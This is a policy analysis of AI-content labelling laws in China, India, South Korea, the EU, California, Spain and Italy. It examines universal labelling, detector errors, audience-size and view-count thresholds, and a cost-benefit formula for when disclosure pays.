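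Marking both kinds of content worked better than explaining the gap. When true headlines carried "TRUE" stamps, only 16.0% of participants thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing an equivalent for images, such as "Human-made". Such a mark could hurt honest people who don't get it, just as true headlines without a stamp were shared less in the experiment. LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed two creators and four viewers, and participants also worried that the category would be ambiguous and that people would use it strategically. The person who posted the photograph of the empty pool could truthfully mark it "Human-made", which might make the false caption more convincing.

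## Could all AI-generated content be labelled instead?

If every exemption leaves more AI-made posts without a label, a legislator could drop the exemptions and adopt universal labelling, which requires visible labels on all, or nearly all, AI-generated content. Nobody would have to decide whether the mayor video is political, whether viewers would think it was real, or whether 200 followers are too few to matter. The rival campaign would gain nothing by passing the video to a supporter with a small account, because the supporter would have to label it too. And if nearly everyone complied, a missing label would be fairly good evidence that a person made the post.

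China comes closest to this, though even its rules don't put a visible label on everything.

### China's two kinds of label

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. AGORA's English version, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and sets no minimum audience. Anyone who publishes AI-generated content through an online platform must declare that it is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling function. A private person who posts the mayor video to 200 followers therefore has the same duty as the campaign.

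In China, companies that offer AI tools must put a machine-readable mark in the metadata of every AI-generated file, with their name or code and a reference number. They must add a visible label only to content that could confuse the public, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's review, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026). The review adds that the rules don't clearly define what counts as confusing.

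The labels can be small. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026), a translation of an article by Yu Yonghe, an official at China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), gives two examples. Text can have "AI" in a corner, like the "TM" beside a trademark. Audio can open with "AI" in Morse code, which is shorter than a spoken notice, but listeners who haven't learned the code won't understand it.

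Platforms must word their notices according to the evidence. They must state that content is AI-generated if the file's metadata shows it, that it may be AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and that they suspect it is AI-generated if they have only found traces of AI.

The main exception lets users ask an AI company for output without a visible label. The company must first state in its terms that labelling is the user's responsibility, and must keep a log for at least six months. The metadata stays in the file. This suits an artist who doesn't want a label across a picture, but companies also use the exception in other ways. Dreamina, an image and video service from TikTok's owner ByteDance, offers output without a visible label to paying subscribers, according to OCPL. ByteDance's overseas video tool, Seedance 2.0, adds no visible label by default, and people in China can reach it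 through a VPN.

### Campaigns against unlabelled content

Yu reports that in the first four months, AI tools labelled more than 150 billion items and platforms added notices to more than 220 million. The first figure works out to over a billion items a day. We can't calculate a compliance rate from either figure because nobody knows how many AI-made items went unlabelled.

The regulator enforces the rules mostly through campaigns. In February 2026, TechNode (2026) reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. In April, the CAC penalised those responsible at three ByteDance services, including Jimeng AI (Dreamina's Chinese name), for failing to label AI content properly (Reuters, *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*, 2026).

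Stricter rules now require uploaders of short videos to choose a label from a set list before they can publish, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026) lists six categories, including AI-generated material and fictionalised content. The mayor video belongs in both of these. 申 (2026) explains in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* that since 14 June the AI label has had to appear within the first three seconds and measure at least 5% of the picture's width.

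A wider campaign against AI misuse had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts by September, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). That total includes violent content, impersonation and material harmful to minors, so it is weak evidence about labelling alone. These numbers are also small compared with the volume of new content. OCPL compares an earlier campaign, which cleared 960,000 items in two months, with more than 130 million videos people upload to the Chinese internet every day.

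Officials have too much content to police, so they have to choose which breaches to pursue. The violations TechNode lists from February are fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and invented incidents. A narrower law would have named roughly the same categories. It would also have told speakers in advance what they have to label, whereas a universal law leaves most of them in breach and relies on officials to ignore the harmless cases.

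### Realistic content in India and South Korea

India's government amended its IT Rules on 10 February 2026 and gave platforms ten days to comply. The amendments cover "synthetically generated information", which Hogan Lovells (2026) describes as artificially created or altered audio and visual material that portrays people or events as if they were real. According to the law firm Freshfields, the definition excludes AI-written text and routine editing in good faith, such as colour adjustment, transcription or compression.

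The mayor video therefore needs a label in India, but an AI-written article about the mayor's contracts does not. Platforms such as Instagram and YouTube must make the label permanent, and the government holds them responsible if they publish synthetic content without one, DW reports. This gives platforms good reason to label anything doubtful, including some real recordings.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to identify its output as AI-generated, and to do so clearly when the output is hard to tell from reality. The duty does not apply to people who only post what they made with the AI. The government promised at least a year without fines, so there has been little enforcement to learn from.

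India's and South Korea's laws apply regardless of audience size, but neither is universal in the way China's duty on uploaders is. India's law does not cover text, and South Korea's does not cover the person who posts the content.

### Nearly everything marked, little labelled

The European Union distinguishes more sharply between marks and visible labels, requiring marks on nearly all synthetic output but visible labels only on deep fakes and some text. The marking duty can be broad because marks don't distract viewers, and because a company can build marking into a tool once instead of asking millions of users to remember it.

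The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law commits signatories to two layers of marking on most content, because no single technique is good enough. The first layer is metadata, time-stamped where possible, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The second is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. A screenshot of the mayor video loses the metadata but may keep the watermark. Signatories have to test their marks against cropping, compression, screenshots, and printing and scanning.

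Plain text is harder to label because it has no file header to hold metadata. The European Commission therefore accepts a watermark alone, and expects one only in text of at least about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. A typical social media post about the pool is shorter than that and needs no mark. Even in longer text, watermarks can give misleading results, so providers may restrict the detector to verified experts such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. An ordinary reader who doubts a long post may then have no way to check it. A PDF or Word document can hold metadata, so it needs both metadata and a watermark.

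The code requires detectors to be free to use, except that a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if its detector is expensive to run. Journalists, researchers and regulators always get free access. Companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, someone with a suspicious video may have to try one company's detector after another, and a negative result from each shows only that none of them found its own company's watermark.

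### Where standard editing ends

Even a rule covering all AI-generated content has to define when editing becomes generation. The EU exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. The European Commission draws the line at changes that affect the content's meaning, style or intent, and gives long lists of examples.

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
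|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Summarising a text, or rewriting it so that its style, structure and meaning change |
| Translating a text | Producing realistic speech in a specific person's voice |
| Blurring faces | Replacing a face |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye | Removing or inserting a person in a way that changes the meaning |
| Turning a black-and-white image into colour | Changing someone's body shape or skin colour |

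Computer code and short items such as image captions are outside the marking duty altogether.

Under some of these distinctions, the same job may or may not require a mark, depending on the form of the output. If the mayor's office has AI translate a speech into Polish as text, the provider need not mark the translation. If the office has AI read the translation aloud in the mayor's voice, the provider must mark the audio, although the words are the same. Anthropic's watermark is present in translations anyway, so a positive result from a detector doesn't mean the law required a mark.

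Other cases call for judgement. Lightening a photograph of the empty pool is standard editing unless it is so extreme that it changes the picture's message. Garina (2026) wrote in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that authorities would have to settle the boundary between deep fakes and ordinary editing case by case. The Commission's final guidelines, published a month later, added examples but still call for a case-by-case assessment of whether an alteration is substantial.

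Universal labelling would therefore remove disputes about the speaker, the subject and the audience, but not about how much AI involvement should require a label. That dispute may be easier to manage, because a deployer can check what the software did to a picture before publishing it, but nobody can know in advance how many people will see it.

### How much platforms label

In the audit that LeeYouk and Karahalios cite, platforms had labelled a third of the deepfakes that experts identified. Chinese platforms have a legal duty to label AI-generated content, but Zilan Qian, who wrote the OCPL review, found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote in early June 2026, nine months after the rules took effect. This was a spot check without a count, and it could only catch videos that a person can recognise as AI-generated, so it can't show what share of AI-generated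 videos lack labels.

Provenance data often fails to reach the platform. Converting a file, exporting it from an editing program or uploading it again can remove the metadata, even when nobody means to hide anything. Watermarks are more durable, but strong compression or regenerating the picture with another AI model can damage them. They are also becoming more common. Google has put its SynthID watermark in more than 100 billion images and videos, and OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs are adopting it, according to the marketing agency 3rd and Lamar (2026).

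YouTube used to rely mainly on uploaders to declare their use of AI. In May 2026 it began adding its own label when an uploader doesn't say whether they used AI and its systems detect significant photorealistic use. It also moved the label for realistic content from the description to directly below the player or, for short videos, onto the picture (*Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, 2026). Labels for cartoons and slightly altered videos remain in the expanded description. The announcement gave no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much undeclared AI content the new system catches.

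Automatic detection at least reaches uploaders who don't realise their editing tool used AI. It does less about people who deliberately answer "no", because YouTube described the automatic label as a response to a missing answer.

### AI in ordinary writing and editing

The first objection to labelling everything is that AI is now used in so much ordinary work that the label would no longer distinguish anything. If 950 of 1,000 posts are labelled "Made with AI", a viewer who sees the label on the mayor video learns almost nothing from it. The viewer can't tell whether AI invented the speech or removed the hiss from a real recording.

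According to a report to Partnership on AI, most AI edits on one platform were only cosmetic or artistic. This is a better guide here than the Chinese total of over a billion labelled items a day. That total shows that AI tools produce a large volume of content, but much of it may have been chatbot answers that nobody published.

Defenders of universal labelling can answer that the label should show the degree of AI use. The EU's optional icons do this simply, with one variant for AI-generated content and another for AI-modified content. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, reports that people in user tests noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word such as "modified". Exempting standard editing would also remove most cosmetic changes from the labelling requirement.

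Labels that distinguish "AI generated" from "AI modified" work well for images and video, where "AI modified" at least prompts viewers to ask what changed. They work less well for text. Someone may draft a complaint about the pool, ask AI to tighten it, restore half the original sentences and add a paragraph that AI suggested. Both labels are partly true of the result, and neither helps a reader judge the complaint. India's decision to exclude AI text avoids this problem but leaves invented news articles unlabelled.

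### Labels that people stop noticing

The second objection is label fatigue, meaning that people ignore a notice they see everywhere. The best evidence from a country with near-universal rules suggests otherwise, but it is weak. In a survey that Yu cites, 76.4% of Chinese internet users had clearly noticed more labels a month after the rules began, and 60% said the labels alerted them effectively and helped them identify AI content. The secretariat of the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards ran the survey, so it was in effect assessing a scheme from its own field. A month is also too soon to find fatigue, because people notice labels most when they are new.

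The experiments give more reason to worry, since many readers in Adena and colleagues' study didn't realise an image was AI-generated even when it had a single label. But no experiment has tested the objection directly by following people through months of a feed in which nearly all AI content is labelled.

A rule could reduce the risk by reserving prominent labels for realistic content, as YouTube does. Viewers of the mayor video would then see a notice on the picture, while someone watching a cartoon sphinx would have to open the description to find one. But someone would again have to decide what is realistic, which brings back one of the disputes that universal labelling was supposed to end.

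China has mostly taken the opposite approach. Since September 2026 its rules have required a conspicuous notice in every episode of a micro-drama made with AI, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). Viewers of these short fictional serials already know that the events never happened. They may still want to know that no actors took part, but if they get used to the notice there, they may be more likely to overlook it on a fake news clip.

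### Errors in both directions

Uploaders don't always declare AI use and marks get lost, so a platform that wants to label everything has to rely on detectors, which are AI models trained to tell AI-made content from human work. OCPL reports that commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but only 55% when AI had changed part of a real one. Accuracy can also fall by up to 40 percentage points when the images come from a newer model than the ones that produced the detector's training images.

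Suppose these scores are the shares of AI posts that a detector catches, and that it also wrongly flags 2% of human-made posts. In a feed of 1,000 posts, the results would be:

| AI posts in the feed | Correct labels | Wrong labels | AI posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, made entirely by AI | 182 | 16 | 18 |
| 200, real images partly changed by AI | 110 | 16 | 90 |
| 20, made entirely by AI | 18 | 20 | 2 |

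More than half the labels in the last row are wrong, although the detector is as good as in the first row. Human-made posts so outnumber AI ones that even a low error rate produces more false labels than true ones. The number of false labels also grows with the number of posts. Rednote receives over nine million posts a day, and if eight million of them were human-made, a detector that mislabelled 2% of those would put false labels on 160,000 posts every day.

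Rednote and Weibo users already complain that platforms have flagged posts they wrote themselves in a popular style. Digital artists have had so much work marked as possibly AI-made that some now livestream themselves drawing to prove otherwise. OCPL adds that wrongly flagged users look for ways to avoid the label, which increases demand for tools that also help people hide real AI use.

Sources disagree on whether Chinese law requires platforms to run detectors. Yu writes that it does not, because many smaller sites lack the capacity, while OCPL treats detection as a duty. The law requires a label once a platform finds traces of AI, but it doesn't specify how hard the platform must look, and China has no binding standard for how accurate detection must be. The EU's code describes detection that doesn't rely on marks as too immature to meet EU law's requirements and leaves it optional.

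The best reply to this objection is to rely on marks wherever they exist. A signed record that a particular tool made a video is very unlikely to appear on a real recording by accident. Someone could copy a mark onto one deliberately, and the European Commission's code requires signatories to test for that. Where there is no mark, "suspected" is a more accurate label than "AI-generated", and China's graded notices allow for it. But viewers may not pay attention to the difference, and either label harms an artist who didn't use AI.

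Appeals help too, but people can use them against accurate labels as well as mistaken ones. YouTube lets uploaders correct a label they think is wrong, except in a few cases, such as videos made with its own AI tools or files whose C2PA metadata shows that AI generated them entirely. An illustrator can use this process to remove the label from a hand-drawn film, and so can the person who uploaded the mayor video, provided they made it with another company's tool and the metadata is gone.

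## How large must an audience be before disclosure is required?

Requiring disclosure only for content with a large audience would spare most people the trouble of labelling and most viewers the clutter of labels. Before choosing a threshold, a legislator has to decide what to count. The private person who posted the mayor video has 200 followers, but the video has two million views. Suppose the platform has 50 million users and the AI tool that made the video has three million monthly users. A threshold of 100,000 would exempt the person if the rule counted followers, but not if it counted views, platform users or tool users.

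### Followers, views, platform users and tool users

| What the rule counts | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's followers | Spain: 1,000,000 on one service or 2,000,000 in all, plus tests of income and output | Registration, and rules on advertising and the protection of minors |
| The speaker's followers | Italy: 500,000 on one platform | Similar rules, and an entry on a public list |
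| The speaker's followers | United Kingdom: about 30,000, in a single case | A ban on endorsing medicines |
| The item's views | None of these rules counts them. Italy comes closest, with an average of 1,000,000 views a month on one platform | The same as for Italian followers |
| The platform's users | California: over 2,000,000 a month | From January 2027, duties to detect and show data about a file's origin |
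| The platform's users | EU: over 45 million a month | Duties to assess and reduce risks to society |
| The AI tool's users | California: over 1,000,000 a month | A duty to offer a free detection tool |

Spain's test is the hardest to meet. *Real Decreto 444/2024* applies only to influencers who earned at least €300,000 from video platforms in the previous year, had the required number of followers, and published at least 24 videos. Someone with five million followers who earned €290,000 from these platforms is therefore exempt. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Spain's media regulator thought the thresholds far too high, and that the decree covers fewer than 10% of the country's influencers.

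Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, chose a lower and simpler test. Its *Linee guida volte a garantire il rispetto delle disposizioni del Testo Unico* (2025) applies to influencers who have at least 500,000 followers or average at least a million monthly views on any one platform. They must then follow the rules on every platform, however small their other accounts are.

The British figure comes from a 2019 Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruling on an Instagram post in which a parenting blogger recommended Sanofi's sleeping tablets. British advertising rules forbid celebrities to endorse medicines. Sanofi argued that the blogger's 32,000 followers were few beside David Beckham's 55 million, but the ASA decided that she was a celebrity because over 30,000 followers showed "the attention of a significant number of people". The post was already labelled "AD", and the number of followers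 did not affect whether the payment had to be disclosed.

The Spanish and Italian thresholds don't settle that question either. Azurally's *Influencers now have a new law* explains that creators of any size in Spain must identify paid promotion as advertising. The thresholds determine who has to follow rules written for broadcasters, and the Spanish government justified its figures on the grounds that leading influencers compete with broadcasters for audiences and advertising. That is a reason to treat the two alike, but it doesn't show that a fake becomes harmful at a million followers. A Spanish draft law on correcting false information is closer in purpose to an AI label, and El Cronista reports that it would apply from a much lower threshold of 100,000 followers on one platform or 200,000 in total.

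Italy also has something close to an AI label for large accounts. In its non-binding *FAQ*, the regulator AGCOM tells influencers above the threshold to declare filters and retouching that substantially change what viewers perceive, such as an effect that viewers could attribute to a product. Influencers don't have to declare marginal corrections.

California's thresholds apply to companies. The California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) covers anyone who produces a publicly accessible generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to CalMatters. The producer must offer a free tool that checks whether its system made or altered an image, video or audio file. A later law, AB 853, delayed this duty until 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms from 1 January 2027, as Orrick (2025) reports. The platform duties apply to social media, file-sharing and mass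 messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users.

Basing the threshold on a tool's number of users makes sense for a duty to build a detector, because a detector costs about as much to build for a thousand users as for ten million. But the number of users is a poor guide to how many people will see a particular file. Millions of people can see a video made with a tool that has only 900 users, and most files made with a popular tool may never leave the user's computer.

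### When is a text "published"?

The EU's duty to label AI-written text has no numerical audience threshold. It covers only published text, which the European Commission interprets as text that an "indeterminate, fairly large number" of unrelated people could read, at the same time or one after another. Whether they have to pay makes no difference. Text shared only within a closed, private group, such as a small group on a messaging app, does not count as published.

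Suppose someone uses AI to write an article about the mayor's contracts, and nobody reviews it. The result depends more on who could open the article than on how many people do:

| Where the article appears | Published? |
|---|---|
| A company's open website with 12 readers | Probably, since anyone could read it |
| A company's intranet with 20,000 employees | No, because it is an internal communication |
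| A chat group of 15 neighbours | No |
| A residents' group of 900 that anyone can join | Probably, since the members are numerous and mostly unrelated |

The wording comes from European cases on broadcasting and copyright. In a case about links to protected works, the EU's Court of Justice treated all potential users of an open website as a fairly large, indeterminate number of people, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Like the 50,000-person test for American broadcasts, this approach counts the potential audience rather than the actual one, so a publisher can apply it before publishing. The Commission gives no figure for a group that is "too small or insignificant", so it is unclear whether borderline groups count.

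Deep fakes must be labelled regardless of audience size. The Commission's examples of deep fakes include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results. The company must label that video even if only its employees see it, but an AI-written message with the same words posted on the intranet needs no label.

The foreseeable audience affects whether something counts as a deep fake, and that audience may include children or older people who know little about AI. The deployer does not have to consider people who see the content only because someone else shared it outside its intended channels. For example, a company that puts an obvious joke video in its newsletter does not have to consider how people would understand it if someone else shared it elsewhere.

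### How the treatment of private speakers changed

In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* covered a case very similar to the mayor video, in which a private person makes a deep fake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy and shares it publicly on social media. The Commission concluded that the person had to label it.

The AI Act exempts "purely personal, non-professional activity". In the draft, the Commission reasoned that a deep fake is not purely personal if its maker shares it publicly and it may affect debate on a matter of public interest, even if the maker earns nothing. A Christmas card with deep fakes of the sender's household remained exempt. In a footnote, the Commission also denied the exemption to anyone who published AI text on matters of public interest.

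The final guidelines, which the Commission approved in July, dropped the mayor example and the footnote. Their examples of exempt use now include deep fakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. The exemption does not cover people who regularly earn money from the activity or act in a business, trade or freelance capacity. The technology site Notebookcheck described the new line as drawn "at money, not at reach". A creator with 3,000 followers who earns a little advertising revenue every month must therefore label a deep fake that only 500 people see, while a private person need not label one that two million people see.

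European data protection law supports the May version. It has a similar exemption for personal and household activities, which the Court of Justice has read narrowly. *Lindqvist* (2003) concerned a Swedish woman who had put information about her parish colleagues on a website. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist* explains that the exemption does not cover publication on the internet to an indefinite number of people. The court later took the same view of a Latvian man, Mr Buivids, who had filmed police officers and put the video on a public website. It seems odd to treat publishing a fake video of officials as purely personal when publishing a real one is not.

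Some respondents to the Commission's consultation also wanted a narrow exemption. IMPF (2026), a trade body for independent music publishers, argued that the exemption should not cover anything people publish or make money from, "including via personal accounts". IMPF's members have a commercial interest in finding AI-generated songs, but the argument also applies to the mayor video, which misleads viewers in the same way whether or not the uploader earns money.

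The July version has practical advantages. People usually know whether they earn money from their posts, but may not know whether a joke about a swimming pool could affect public debate. The May version also had no minimum audience, so a critic of the mayor would have had to label a public post with 12 views. The threat of a fine could have discouraged political speech that the law is supposed to protect, including anonymous speech.

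The data protection cases are not conclusive either. SCL's *Buivids*, a legal commentary, criticizes that ruling, arguing that the court had already confused the subject of a recording with its purpose. On that view, someone can have a personal reason for posting something that everyone can see. Moreover, data protection law protects the person in the video, whereas an AI label mainly informs viewers. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice could still decide that the May version was right.

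In the draft, the Commission also wrote that criminal activities could not be purely personal, but the final section on the exemption no longer includes this. Interface's *Contribution to the European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026) had asked the Commission to go further and confirm that non-consensual sexual deep fakes are never exempt, even in private chats. Threatening someone with such a deep fake of them can do great harm even if nobody else sees it. But the victim already knows it is fake, so a ban protects them better than a label would.

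### Deriving a threshold

A label is worth requiring if the harm it prevents is greater than the burden it imposes. Suppose that burden has a fixed part *c*, such as the time the speaker spends adding the label, and a part *k* for each viewer, such as a moment's attention. Without a label, each viewer has a chance *m* of being misled, and each misled viewer causes or suffers harm *h*. A label would keep a share *r* of those viewers from being misled.

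With *N* viewers, the label prevents harm worth *Nmrh* and costs *c* + *kN*. It is therefore worthwhile when:

*Nmrh* > *c* + *kN*

Subtracting *kN* from both sides and dividing by *mrh* − *k* gives the threshold:

*N* > *c* / (*mrh* − *k*)

The division works only if *mrh* is larger than *k*. Otherwise the label does the average viewer no net good, and adding viewers makes matters worse.

Suppose adding a label takes $2 worth of the speaker's time and $0.001 worth of each viewer's attention, which is about a quarter of a second at $15 an hour. Suppose also that the content would mislead one viewer in ten, the label would correct a fifth of those, and each misled viewer means $0.10 of harm. The label then prevents $0.002 of harm per viewer, which leaves a gain of $0.001 after subtracting the cost of attention. At that rate, the total benefit exceeds the $2 cost of adding the label when the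 audience is larger than 2,000.

The table changes only the harm per misled viewer:

| Harm per misled viewer | Audience above which a label pays |
|---|---|
| $0.04 | No audience is large enough |
| $0.06 | 10,000 |
| $0.10 | 2,000 |
| $0.50 | 222 |
| $5.00 | 20 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has precisely measured the harm of believing a fake, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. Between the second and third rows, the harm less than doubles while the threshold falls to a fifth. When the harm is $0.04, even a video with a billion views shouldn't have a label. A legislator therefore has to consider the subject of the content, and the harm a false belief about it would do, before audience size. Otherwise there is no way to tell whether an audience of 2,000, or even a billion, is large enough to require disclosure.

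The label's design also affects the threshold. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, a prominent warning removed most of a fake confession's influence. If a label corrected 60% of misled viewers instead of 20%, the threshold would fall from 2,000 to 400. A small caption that corrected only 5% would not be worth requiring for an audience of any size. A legislator who sets a low threshold but allows labels that viewers hardly notice could burden many speakers without helping anyone.

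The formula includes the effect on viewers but not the damage to the mayor's reputation, which can be serious even if few people believe the fake. It also omits the side effects on unlabelled posts and measures the speaker's burden only in minutes, although a person who fears a fine may decide not to post at all. The threshold would be lower if the formula included the reputational damage and higher if it included this deterrent effect.

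### Viral posts, village elections and bought followers

Any threshold based on followers exempts the private person with 200 followers, however widely the video spreads. Italy's alternative test would also miss the video, even if its uploader were a professional, because AGCOM averages views over six months. In its worked example, an account gets between 100,000 and three million views a month, 6.6 million in all, and meets the threshold with an average of 1.1 million. An account with two million views in one month and none in the other five would average 333,333 and fall short. Averaging is a sensible way to identify people with a steady audience, but it works poorly for detecting a single widely seen fake.

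A village election causes the opposite problem. Suppose a fake video of a council candidate reaches 400 people in a village where 20 votes decide the result. If it misleads one viewer in ten, 40 people vote with a false belief, twice the winning margin. A threshold in the thousands would miss this video. A rule could instead count the share of the electorate that an item reaches, so that 400 people would matter more in a village than in a capital city. But a platform or a candidate's supporters may not know which viewers can vote there. In the formula, the harm per misled voter is high, and at $5, a label would be worth its cost from the twenty-first viewer.

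Follower counts are also easy to inflate. Under a 10,000-follower rule, an account with 12,000 bought followers and 50 real readers would need a label. A rival could also buy followers for someone else's account to push it over the threshold. Italy's earlier plan offered some protection because it required a million followers and, according to nss magazine, reactions on at least 2% of an influencer's content. The current test omits the reaction requirement. Counting views doesn't remove the problem, since AGCOM includes repeat views by the same user.

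Someone who wants to stay below a threshold can split the audience instead. Forty accounts with 9,000 followers each have 360,000 followers between them (though some people may follow several), and none of them would have to label anything under a 10,000-follower rule. Existing rules deal with this in different ways:

- Spain adds up an influencer's followers across services. Someone with 900,000 on each of two platforms has 1.8 million, which is still below the combined threshold of two million.
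- Italy does not add accounts together, but the same person would be over the line on both platforms and bound by the rules on all others.
- A draft California bill from the 2023–24 session counted views over seven days across all the accounts a user controlled, according to LegiPlex. It set the line at the top 6% of the platform's users, or at 15,000 followers.

Adding up audiences across accounts works only if the platform or regulator knows that one person controls the accounts. It also fails when a campaign relies on private supporters, who control their own accounts. A rule about fakes would work better if it counted the views of every copy of the same video, whoever posted it. Fingerprinting, which recognises a file by its content, can find many of these copies. IMPF wants the EU to treat it as more than an optional fallback for AI music. A platform could use the same technique for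 the mayor video, though it might miss heavily edited copies.

### Staying just below the line

Research on campaign donations shows that people respond to disclosure thresholds. American states require campaigns to disclose donors who give above a certain amount, which ranged from $1 to $300 at the time of *Political Participation and Civic Courage* (La Raja, 2014). In the paper's survey experiment, some people gave less, or nothing, to avoid revealing their identities. The effect was stronger for people surrounded by others with different political views.

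An AI label is less intrusive than a public record of someone's name and politics, so ordinary users may have less reason than donors to avoid disclosure. Campaigns have more reason than ordinary users, because viewers in the New York University experiment trusted candidates less when their advertisements carried an AI disclaimer. Uploaders can't control their view counts as exactly as donors control the amounts they give. But a campaign can choose which account posts a video, and if the threshold is 10,000 views, an uploader can delete the video at 9,900 and post it again.

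A threshold is easiest to avoid when the speaker controls the number and can check it in advance. A creator can stay below Spain's minimum of 24 videos by stopping at 23, or by publishing one long video instead of two short ones. Italy counts an influencer's followers on the thirtieth day before the influencer submits the registration form. A fixed date makes the count easy to prove, but an influencer near the threshold may be able to time the submission so that the count falls on a convenient day. These examples don't show that influencers in either country have avoided the thresholds this way.

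A legislator can weaken the incentive to stay just below a threshold by measuring audience size over a longer period, combining the audiences of accounts with the same owner, or keeping the extra duty small. A person who has to register, keep records and add labels on reaching 10,000 followers has a strong incentive to stay at 9,900. The incentive is much weaker if the only new duty is to tick a box.

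### A duty that begins at a view count

The simplest remedy for viral posts is to require disclosure once an item reaches a certain number of views. A private person could post an AI-generated video of a mayor without a label, but would have to add one at, say, 10,000 views.

Suppose 1,000 people with small accounts each post one realistic AI video. Of these, 999 get 100 views each and one gets two million. With the figures that gave a threshold of 2,000 viewers, the three possible rules compare as follows:

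| Rule | Harm prevented | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label all 1,000 videos from the start | $4,200 | $4,100 | $100 |
| Label only the viral video, after 10,000 views | $3,980 | $1,992 | $1,988 |
| Label only the viral video, after 1,000,000 views | $2,000 | $1,002 | $998 |

Nearly all the harm comes from one video, so labelling that video late does more net good than labelling every video on time. This result depends on the fixed cost of $2 to label each of the other 999 uploads. If adding a label took only a few cents' worth of time, labelling every video would do slightly more net good. The calculation also assumes that the first 10,000 views are no more harmful per view than later ones, which may be false if the first viewers are the mayor's voters.

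The uploader may be offline when a video's audience reaches 10,000, which would delay disclosure. The platform could reduce this delay by asking about AI use at upload and showing the label only once enough people have watched. Uploaders would have to answer a question each time, but viewers wouldn't see thousands of unnecessary labels. The system would still depend on uploaders answering correctly.

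It would be harsh to fine someone because strangers shared their joke widely enough overnight to pass the audience threshold. A fair rule would require the platform to notify the poster first, allow a reasonable time to respond, and penalize only a refusal to disclose. However, a fast-spreading video may reach most of its audience before the deadline.

### Tiered duties

A rule could set several thresholds, with heavier duties for larger audiences. Italy already regulates influencers this way. Its communications regulator, AGCOM, merely invites smaller influencers to be open about advertising, but requires those above the threshold to join a public list and follow a detailed code. Some bans, such as the one on gambling advertisements, apply to all influencers.

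For AI content, the lowest tier could require only that people leave the machine-readable mark in place. A visible label could become compulsory at a higher view count, and record-keeping could apply only to speakers who regularly reach very large audiences. Small steps between tiers would reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold. They would also spare small groups, such as a swimming club with one publicity volunteer, the paperwork.

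Tiers would make the rule more complex. Speakers would have to know which tier they were in, and viewers would find it even harder to tell what a missing label means. The tiers would also need to vary by subject, because a scale that exempts a harmless holiday video until it reaches 10,000 viewers would also exempt an election video shown to every voter in the village. A two-step rule could be a reasonable compromise. It would require disclosure at any audience size for the few kinds of content that do serious harm in small groups, and only above a high view count for other realistic content.

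### Platforms that label what many people see

Platforms can apply a view threshold more easily than uploaders, because they have the count and can still act when it rises. They may also be able to label content whose author doesn't have to. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to society. The European Commission says the possible measures include prominent markings on realistic fakes, whether or not they were made with AI. A very large platform could therefore mark the private person's mayor video, although the July guidelines exempt that person from labelling it. This makes the exemption easier to defend, but the Digital Services Act lets platforms choose other measures instead.

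From January 2027, California will require large platforms to check whether files contain certain data about their origin and to give users a way to see it, according to LexBlog. The law can also cover mass messaging services that let users send something to more than 100 people at once, according to GovBuddy. A screen recording of the mayor video may retain none of the origin data. California legislators have also considered AB 2713, a bill that would exempt platforms from acting on data that doesn't follow widely adopted technical standards, CalMatters reports.

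Where the data are missing, a view threshold makes careful checking feasible. Staff could not examine all of Rednote's nine million daily posts, but if one in 10,000 passed 100,000 views, they would have only about 900 a day to check. They could look for the original recording, ask the mayor's office or consult several detectors, which should produce fewer false labels than relying on a single detector. An uploader who disagreed could appeal to someone who had seen the video.

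This approach puts the work on companies with the means to do it rather than on the person who posted a joke. It also gives those companies more power over political speech. It works least well in small places. The fake about the village candidate would never come near 100,000 views, and a local forum with 3,000 members would fall below both California's and the EU's platform thresholds even if everyone in the village used it.

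## Which subjects should require disclosure?

A fake that reaches 400 people could decide a village election, but a fake about someone's holiday would hardly matter to an audience that size. Lawmakers have therefore based disclosure rules partly on subject. The EU requires labels on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, and most American states regulate AI in election campaigns.

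### Harm, time and expectations

False beliefs do much more harm on some subjects than on others. Mistaking an AI picture of a beach for a photograph does very little harm, but someone who believes an unchecked AI article claiming that a diet can replace their medicine could become seriously ill, even if only 30 people read the article.

The time available for a correction matters too. In the earlier worked example, a label was worth its cost above 222 viewers if each misled viewer meant $0.50 of harm. But some misled viewers may see a correction elsewhere before they act on the false belief, which leaves less harm for the label to prevent:

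| Misled viewers who see a correction in time | Audience above which a label pays |
|---|---|
| None | 222 |
| Half | 500 |
| 80% | 2,000 |
| 90% | No audience is large enough |

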